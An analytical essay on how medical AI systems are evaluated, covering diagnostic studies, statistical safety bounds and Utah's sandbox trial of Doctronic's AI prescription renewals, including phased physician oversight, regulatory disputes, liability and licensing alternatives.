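A model has produced some of its most impressive results in emergency medicine. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced specialists in internal medicine read what the record contained at three points in each visit and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

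| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. This supports premise 3, that competence survives missing information, and goes against the headache study, in which models became less safe as facts disappeared. The two results are compatible, though. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinical staff wrote even the triage notes and had already decided which details were worth recording. The tasks also differed, since Brodeur and colleagues asked for a list of diagnoses, while the unsafe answers in the headache study were mostly about what to do next.

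In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey also draws that distinction. The model gave a second opinion on paper, and nobody had to act on it. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the study has no analysis of which patients the model got wrong. At triage, the model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 cases. If those were mostly minor complaints, the risk is small, but if they were mostly heart attacks in people with unusual symptoms, a 67% average is not reassuring. In a separate set of 20 teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

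The early version of o1 had a median score of 89% on five cases about how to treat a patient, against 34% for doctors with conventional resources. The Substack critic allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. One possible reason is that a marking scheme with points for each sensible step rewards whoever writes the most, and fatigue doesn't limit how much a language model writes. The critic also quotes Hopkins and Cornelisse, who wrote in a commentary accompanying the study in Science that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

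Unlike o1, Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has to ask for the facts. It starts with a little information about a case and requests further history or tests one step at a time. A language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the cost of each test. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the peer-reviewed study appeared in Science on 22 October.

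The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026), in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"). On records of American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. For the journal cases, 36% is the fairer figure, since a sensible doctor would look up a rare disease. Even that comparison favours the system, because hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams, an objection Park credits to the technology site TechCrunch.

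Journal cases also differ from ordinary ones because each has an interesting diagnosis. A system that keeps looking until it finds something rare would do well on them but might order many tests for someone with a simple cold. Microsoft's system takes cost into account, which should help, and the emergency records are closer to ordinary work. Still, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

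Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, came closer to testing a whole job. Their agent, MIRA, worked in a copy of a hospital's record system, disconnected from any real hospital. It questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered and interpreted tests, prescribed drugs, scheduled procedures and decided on admissions, using 11 tools with more than 85,000 options. The 574 cases covered eight diagnoses and came from MIMIC-IV, a database of old records from Beth Israel Deaconess.

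Ten physicians worked on 311 of the cases given to MIRA, an AI agent. A supplement to the commentary *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports diagnostic accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA and 78.1% for the physicians. MIRA requested 53.5% of the procedures counted as relevant, and the physicians requested 38.3%. MIRA used models from 2024, so an agent using a current model would probably do better. But it failed to request nearly half of the relevant procedures. Some of those may reflect one hospital's habits, which would explain why the physicians requested even fewer.

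The simulated patient is the main weakness. Its answers came from histories that clinicians had already written up, and Ferber and colleagues left out cases with incomplete documentation. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, they acknowledge that such a patient may give a more structured account than a real one in an emergency. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol, who is generally enthusiastic about medical AI, calls the findings preliminary. Jakob Kather, a senior member of the team, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot in a statement from his research centre, EKFZ for Digital Health. An autopilot takes over routine work while a pilot remains in the cockpit, so the comparison is closer to human review than to autonomous practice.

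A better diagnosis also does not guarantee a better outcome. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, a reply to the JAMA essay, the physician Sumant Ranji bases his caution on medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care. Researchers in that field distinguish between what clinicians do and what happens to patients. In the randomised trial at Penda's clinics, the AI tool clearly improved what clinicians did but had no clear benefit for patients' outcomes.

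### AMIE with a hundred clinic patients

AMIE, a conversational system from Google, has gone further than the others by talking to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms to it by text before an appointment at a primary care clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. Google Research reports that no supervisor needed to, and that 98 of the patients attended their appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Evaluators rated its lists and overall plans about as highly as the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans higher on practicality and cost.

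AMIE had done better than that in simulations. With actors as patients, it included the right diagnosis among its top three in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for doctors. Evaluators judged 95% of a later version's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors'. Those figures come from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The comparison is loose because the versions of AMIE differ. One likely reason for the smaller lead in the clinic is that doctors met their patients there, while those in the simulations had to consult by text chat, which they weren't used to.

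The patients were also selected. Sivanathan and colleagues report that clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Each had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer instead of a phone. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but because of them it could not show how AMIE responds to a patient who needs emergency care. AMIE also only gave patients possibilities to discuss with their doctor and made no decisions itself.

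### How much safety a clean record proves

Even with a fairly high rate of problems, 100 conversations could pass without a safety stop by chance. If each conversation independently has a probability p of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 conversations, this is 37% when p is 1% and about 5% when p is 3%.

Statisticians usually treat an event rate as ruled out if it would produce n cases without an event less than 5% of the time. The highest rate p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the event's rate is called the rule of three.

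| Cases with no serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harmed per million patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4.5% | 45,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 67 in the top row are the Kenyan consultations in which clinicians adopted harmful advice without any known harm to the patient. The bound is the highest rate of harm consistent with the record, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

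A safety record with one event is still usable, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two events it rises to about 6.3/n. Suppose doctors cause serious harm in one case in 1,000. To show that its model does so less often, a company would need about 3,000 cases in a row with no serious harm. A model exactly as safe as the doctors would have only a 5% chance of completing that many without serious harm, and one twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. A company with a safer model would therefore be wise to plan for many more cases and allow for a few events.

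The rule also assumes that the cases resemble those the system will later handle and that somebody would notice any harm. AMIE's 3% applies only to patients like those in the study, so it doesn't cover emergencies. It also refers only to how often a supervisor stepped in, and a supervisor watching a conversation can't see a tumour that AMIE failed to mention and the patient didn't know about.

### A system that answers only when it is confident

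A confidence threshold can reduce a system's errors by letting it act alone only on diagnoses it scores above a chosen level and leaving the rest to a clinician. In a March 2026 preprint, *From Concept to Clinic*, Saenz, Schumacher and colleagues tested an autonomous system for online primary care with such a threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues call it the first large study of its kind in which the clinicians and the system made their diagnoses independently.

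The main result is a 96.3% match between the system's leading diagnosis and the clinician's, but it covers only the 1,094 encounters above the confidence threshold, which Saenz and colleagues had fixed in advance. In the encounters below the threshold, the two matched 87.0% of the time. The system was therefore about three and a half times as likely to disagree with the clinician when its confidence was low, so the confidence scores were informative.

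Agreement across all patients depends on what share of them clear the threshold. The next table shows agreement per 1,000 patients for three possible shares, calculated from the two published rates.

| Share above the threshold | Agreement across all patients | Disagreements if the system treats everyone | Disagreements if a clinician takes the cases below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 84 | 19 |
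| 70% | 93.5% | 65 | 26 |
| 90% | 95.4% | 46 | 33 |

The last column counts errors only in cases where the system would act alone. The threshold reduces these errors in every row, and when half of the patients are above it, it removes more than three quarters of them. This is a real gain in safety, but clinicians have to spend time on the remaining cases. The 96.3% figure does not measure the system's accuracy on patients in general, and it can't be fairly compared with doctors' results on all of their patients, because doctors presumably also do better on the cases a model finds easy. A fair comparison would use the same cases for both.

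The threshold excluded 82.1% of the worst mistakes, the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one, but let the rest through because the system was confident about them. A higher threshold would probably exclude more of these and send more patients to the clinician, but no threshold can exclude an error that the system makes with complete confidence.

Before applying the threshold, Saenz and colleagues had also limited the cases to encounters about a single problem that had ended with a fairly definite diagnosis. Whether a diagnosis is definite usually becomes clear only after a clinician has dealt with the patient. A system working alone would have to recognise these patients when they arrive, and the study does not show that it can.

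Agreement with a clinician is a slightly odd measure of quality. Suppose the clinicians were right in 90% of the encounters. A perfect system would then agree with them 90% of the time and look worse than the tested system, which agreed 96.3% of the time. To agree that often, the tested system would have to make the same mistakes as the clinicians in at least 6.3% of encounters. Very high agreement may therefore mean that both are nearly always right or that they tend to make the same mistakes, and only following up the patients could distinguish the two.

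Clinicians agree with each other less often than that. At the Mayo Clinic in 2020, diagnoses made by video matched those from a later in-person visit in 86.9% of 2,393 cases, and in 81.3% of those in primary care, according to *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine*. Even the 87.0% on the excluded cases is about as high, but the second Mayo clinician could examine the patient and had new information, which is a good reason to change a diagnosis.

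One of the paper's five authors is "N. Khosla", very probably Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health and co-wrote the JAMA essay. If so, the head of a company with an interest in autonomous care helped write both the argument for it and one of the main pieces of evidence. The team did fix the threshold in advance, which strengthens the study because they could not pick whichever level gave the best figure afterwards. A replication by people with no stake in the product would still be very valuable.

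### How few of the studies are trials

The studies above are among the best available. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025, of which 19 were randomised trials that used real-world data. An earlier review of 519 evaluations found that only 5% had used data from real patient care.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched more widely, up to June 2026, and found 11,628 publications, of which 2.5% used any randomised, controlled or prospective design. They counted 84 randomised trials, rather than 19, mainly because they covered more publications and used a looser definition. Systems that act with some independence were the fastest-growing subject, but only 7 of the 678 publications on them used one of these stronger designs.

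The trials also tend to test old models. The typical randomised trial evaluated a model that was 21 months old by publication, compared with 3 months for the typical preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the choice of model contributes more to this gap than the time it takes to run a trial. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 of them. Half of the trials that named a model did not identify the version.

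This weakens both sides' arguments. Opponents of autonomy can't use a trial of a 2024 model to show that today's models are unsafe, and supporters have no trial of today's models to cite. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest choosing the newest model when a trial is registered, or designing the trial to let researchers swap in a newer one. The second option would suit a clinic, which will want to update its software anyway, but the results would then cover a series of models, and their average might mask a dangerous version.

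### An eye test that works without a doctor

Medicine already has a precedent for allowing software to work on its own on the basis of a trial. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, though it is not a language model. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs, either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

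The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, led by Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder. A specialist reading centre graded better images of the same eyes without seeing the software's answers. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the minimums the researchers had set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%.

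At those rates, among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, the software would miss about 13 and refer about 84 who don't have it. The risk was acceptable partly because many people with diabetes never get their eyes examined, and PHTI recommends that as the fair comparison. The disease also usually progresses slowly, so a test the following year has a good chance of finding what the first one missed. A patient who is referred needlessly has to go to an extra appointment.

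Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on the exact decision it would make, with the kind of patients it would see and the clinic staff who would operate it. The case for letting it work alone rested on that test rather than on general knowledge of eyes, and the authorisation covered only that decision. By the same route, a language model would gain autonomy one task at a time. Utah has chosen routine prescription renewals for its trial, and they are a natural place to begin because the patient already has a diagnosis and a drug.

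## How regulators decide whether an AI may practise

Utah began a trial of automated prescription renewals with the company Doctronic in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

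Doctronic based its case on its own study of 500 online urgent-care visits rather than on exam scores. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is closer to practice than an exam is, but finding the cause of a fever is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Eric Bressman, who co-wrote the proposal to license AI systems much like clinicians, thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch.

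### The rules Utah set aside

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a government waives certain rules so that a company can try a product under agreed conditions. Utah has had one for AI since 2024. To waive a rule, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the sandbox, has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Both agencies signed the contract with Doctronic, the office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), in October 2025.

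Under the contract, the division will not:

- treat the AI's renewals as practising without a licence
- discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided
- require the AI to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as other telehealth providers must.

A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who had no contact with the patient, and the state has promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI.

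To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and pays a fee, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives as $4. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a physician. About 190 medicines in nine groups are eligible, from vitamins and heartburn tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

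### From checking every renewal to checking a few

The contract divides the trial into three phases. In the first, physicians check the AI's decisions for 250 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. In the second, they check its decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the prescriptions have gone out. In the third, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In later accounts, these numbers apply to each group of medicines separately. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete 250 renewals in each of the nine groups before it could leave the first phase. This raises the minimum number of checks before release from 250 to 2,250. The change is sensible because a good record with eye drops is weak evidence that the system is safe with blood thinners.

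In the second phase, the AI begins to practise on its own, although physicians still review every case afterwards. A doctor who finds a mistake can phone the patient, but the patient may already have been taking the drug for days.

The phases resemble a doctor's residency, in which supervisors gradually allow more independence. But a residency runs for a set time and covers a range of work, while Utah counts cases of one task. For a task this narrow, counting cases is arguably better, since a year with few patients would show very little. The supervision is weaker, though, because in the first phase Doctronic's own physicians checked the AI's work using information it had gathered. A resident's supervisor can examine the patient and normally has no financial stake in whether the resident passes.

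The contract also lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The researchers who tested the eye-disease software IDx-DR, by contrast, set their minimum figures before testing it.

The trial has moved slowly. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals, so at most two of the nine groups can have reached 250. At that pace the first phase would last almost three years, even if the renewals were spread evenly across the groups. The figures come from data Doctronic reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October, according to Nonalgorithmic.

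The contract ran for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Since Nonalgorithmic described the service as available in November, the state has presumably extended the contract. Unless far more people use the service or the state lowers the threshold, the trial could end with little or no evidence about how the AI performs when nobody checks its decisions first.

### What 97% agreement with doctors means

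Doctronic has said that its system agreed with human doctors 97% of the time and that there were no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the figures behind the 97%, which cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases reviewed.

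The next table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests. It assumes that physicians' opinions of the cases the AI passed on for clinical reasons apply to everything it declined to renew.

| AI's decision | Physicians' opinion | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
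| Do not renew | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Do not renew | Physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% covers only the top three rows. Across all five rows, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed some of the 655 approvals, they might have objected to a few.

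High agreement is also easy to achieve if most requests are harmless. Suppose that 95 of every 100 renewals are safe. A program that approved all 100 would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and let through all five dangerous ones. A more informative measure is the share of requests needing a doctor that the AI referred to one. The table has about 215 such requests: 193 where a physician agreed with the AI's refusal and 22 that neither physician would approve. The AI caught 90% of them, or only about 75% if the first physician's opinion is the standard. Doctronic's system evidently does much better than approving everything, but both figures are less reassuring than 97%.

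Agreement between the AI and the doctor also can't reveal a danger that neither knows about, such as a new kidney problem the patient doesn't mention.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. If those 13 were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, they make up more than 2%. At that rate, about 20 such renewals in each group of medicines would reach a pharmacy during the second phase before any doctor objected. Not all of them would hurt someone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, rated the disagreements seen so far as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

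The absence of adverse events is weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own, because in the first phase a doctor could stop any renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Even if nobody had checked, 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a true harm rate of up to 0.5%, by the rule of three. Harm may also go unreported, because a patient who bleeds two months after a renewal may never connect the two.

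Michelle Mello, a professor at Stanford, criticised Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot early on for having no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started one with ten volunteer clinicians. These clinicians would need the patients' full medical records to find the errors that Doctronic's physicians could not have seen.

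### What the AI cannot see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) addresses whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' records from their doctors. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a doctor's record may also show recent blood tests, a pregnancy, or a note that the patient should stop taking the drug.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse both why. It decided against a strict requirement because that would exclude some of the people who need the service most. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also noted that other prescribers often know little about the patient. A Utah pharmacist, for example, may give an emergency refill without asking the doctor. The office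 conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient.

The state also considered the harm from people not taking their medicines, which is linked to an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, so quicker renewals could solve only part of it. The state had no robust evidence of benefits after the first three months, and most of the measurements come in later phases.

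The weakest part of the office's reasoning is its assumption that the list leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. The list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests to be safe. The office itself proposed blood tests for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the same list. An article in JAMA Internal Medicine, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, points out that rules cannot trigger escalation based on data the system does not have.

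### The medical board's call to halt the trial

Utah's medical board learned of the programme only after it had started. In March its chair, Alan Smith, told officials he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires someone to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and make sure the drug still works, and that otherwise people may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

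The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory. The department also told reporters that the concerns seemed to be "rooted in misperceptions", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctronic said it was following the process as designed, with physicians involved throughout.

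The state's reply is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was worried about an AI renewing drugs without a doctor, which the later phases are meant to allow. The board's argument also has a weakness, because many renewals by human doctors wouldn't meet its standard either. In ordinary clinics, a covering doctor often approves a queue of refills with little individual review.

The board got some of what it wanted, though not the suspension. Two weeks later, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that patients taking three blood thinners and similar drugs answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Perrone reports that the state has since removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats. The office and the board have also set up a joint working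 group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to keep pressing for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes such opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but the state came to agree with them about flecainide. Public Citizen, a consumer group with no such interest, also argues in its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills that medical boards, not commerce departments, should decide how clinics use AI.

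Meanwhile the programme has grown. In March Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose chatbot can renew some psychiatric drugs but can't diagnose, change doses or switch medicines, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that by October Utah also had pilots with the companies Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Mello had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of Doctronic's medicines low-risk, but thinks approving one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use than anyone first intended. Utah approved the newer pilots before most of Doctronic's groups of medicines could have finished the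 first phase.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A patient harmed by a doctor can complain to the medical board or sue. In Doctronic's case, the state has given up some of its power to discipline, so patients must rely more on lawsuits. The contract preserves their right to sue.

Doctronic's terms of service made that right much less useful. In May the AI office found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting claims about AI renewals from the limit. The article in JAMA Internal Medicine, published on 31 August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration for each dispute.

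Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, but a patient benefits from that only if their claim succeeds. Because of the waiver on records, the patient may also have no record of what happened. The company must log every step of the AI's decisions, so the evidence should exist, but the company holds it. Mello notes that courts have not worked out who is liable for this kind of AI, mostly because no one has brought them a case.

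### Licences, devices and job titles

There are several alternatives to Utah's approach. Bressman and colleagues want a licence that an AI earns in stages, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them modelled on a Cicero Institute template. By contrast, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in November 2026 that only people can hold a physician's licence, though it accepts that AI tools can help doctors. A company can also ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise its product as a medical device. Some states restrict what an AI may call itself, including Oregon, which has banned any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

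| Route | Role of exam scores | Evidence required | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's sandbox | None | Physicians' checks, which become less frequent | The company, if a patient sues and wins |
| Staged licence for AI | First step, with a test for each competence | A supervised pilot | Probably the company, which could also lose the licence |
| Licences for people only | None for the AI | The doctor's own training and exams | The doctor who uses the AI |
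| Device authorisation | None | Studies of the product in its intended use | Probably the manufacturer, perhaps with the clinic |
| Limits on job titles | None | None | Whoever misuses the title |

The staged licence is the only route that takes exam results into account, and even there a pass leads only to supervised work. Its requirements would also have the advantage of being public and the same for every company. Bressman compares today's situation to American medicine in the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards for doctors.

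Because companies keep updating their models, a licence for an AI would have to apply to a particular version or require new tests after each update. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a model, because this could leave everyone who relies on it without care on the same day, whereas suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients.

The AMA's policy keeps responsibility with one identifiable person, but it would not have stopped Utah. The AMA does not issue licences, and Utah let Doctronic practise without one by agreeing not to enforce the law against doing so. Bressman told Perrone that the effect is the same as licensing, "whether or not we want to call it that". Oregon's law can usefully prevent patients from believing that a chatbot is a nurse, but the chatbot could give the same advice under another name. Doctronic already has to tell patients and pharmacists that they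 are dealing with AI.

Device authorisation probably requires the strongest evidence, as it did for IDx-DR, but no one is making Doctronic seek it. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical technology and the states regulate the people who practise medicine. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that the AI meets the definition of a device. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Aaron argues that neither federal nor state safeguards are in use, because the FDA is holding back and Utah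 is waiving its own rules. He would suspend the trial and redesign it.

### Practising law without a licence

American states also forbid practising law without a licence. Practising law roughly means applying it to a particular client's problem or representing that client in court. Anyone may publish general legal information, and people may represent themselves. A book on eviction is therefore lawful, but a neighbour who charges a tenant for advice on which defence to use may be breaking the law. In a single conversation, a chatbot can explain eviction law and then produce a finished court document for a particular tenant.

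Someone who has passed the bar exam still may not represent a client until they are admitted as a lawyer, so GPT-4's pass in 2023 did not entitle it to represent clients either.

In 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had engaged in the unauthorised practice of law. Such a claim raises the question of whether a chatbot's answers are legal practice or just information. If they are practice, it also raises the question of whether the developer is responsible or only the person who used them. A broad ruling against developers would push them to block specific legal advice, including for people who can't afford a lawyer. If developers are never responsible, a tenant who files a bad document bears the whole loss, without the malpractice insurance a lawyer might have had.

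A company could instead ask for a trial like Doctronic's, since Utah's AI office accepts applications from any sector. The trial might begin with replies to eviction notices, with lawyers checking the first few hundred before tenants file them. The office would need the consent of whoever regulates lawyers, usually a state's highest court. Checking in advance would matter even more here than for most of the drugs Doctronic handles, because a doctor can often stop a wrong prescription after a few days, but a tenant who misses the deadline for raising a defence may not get another chance.
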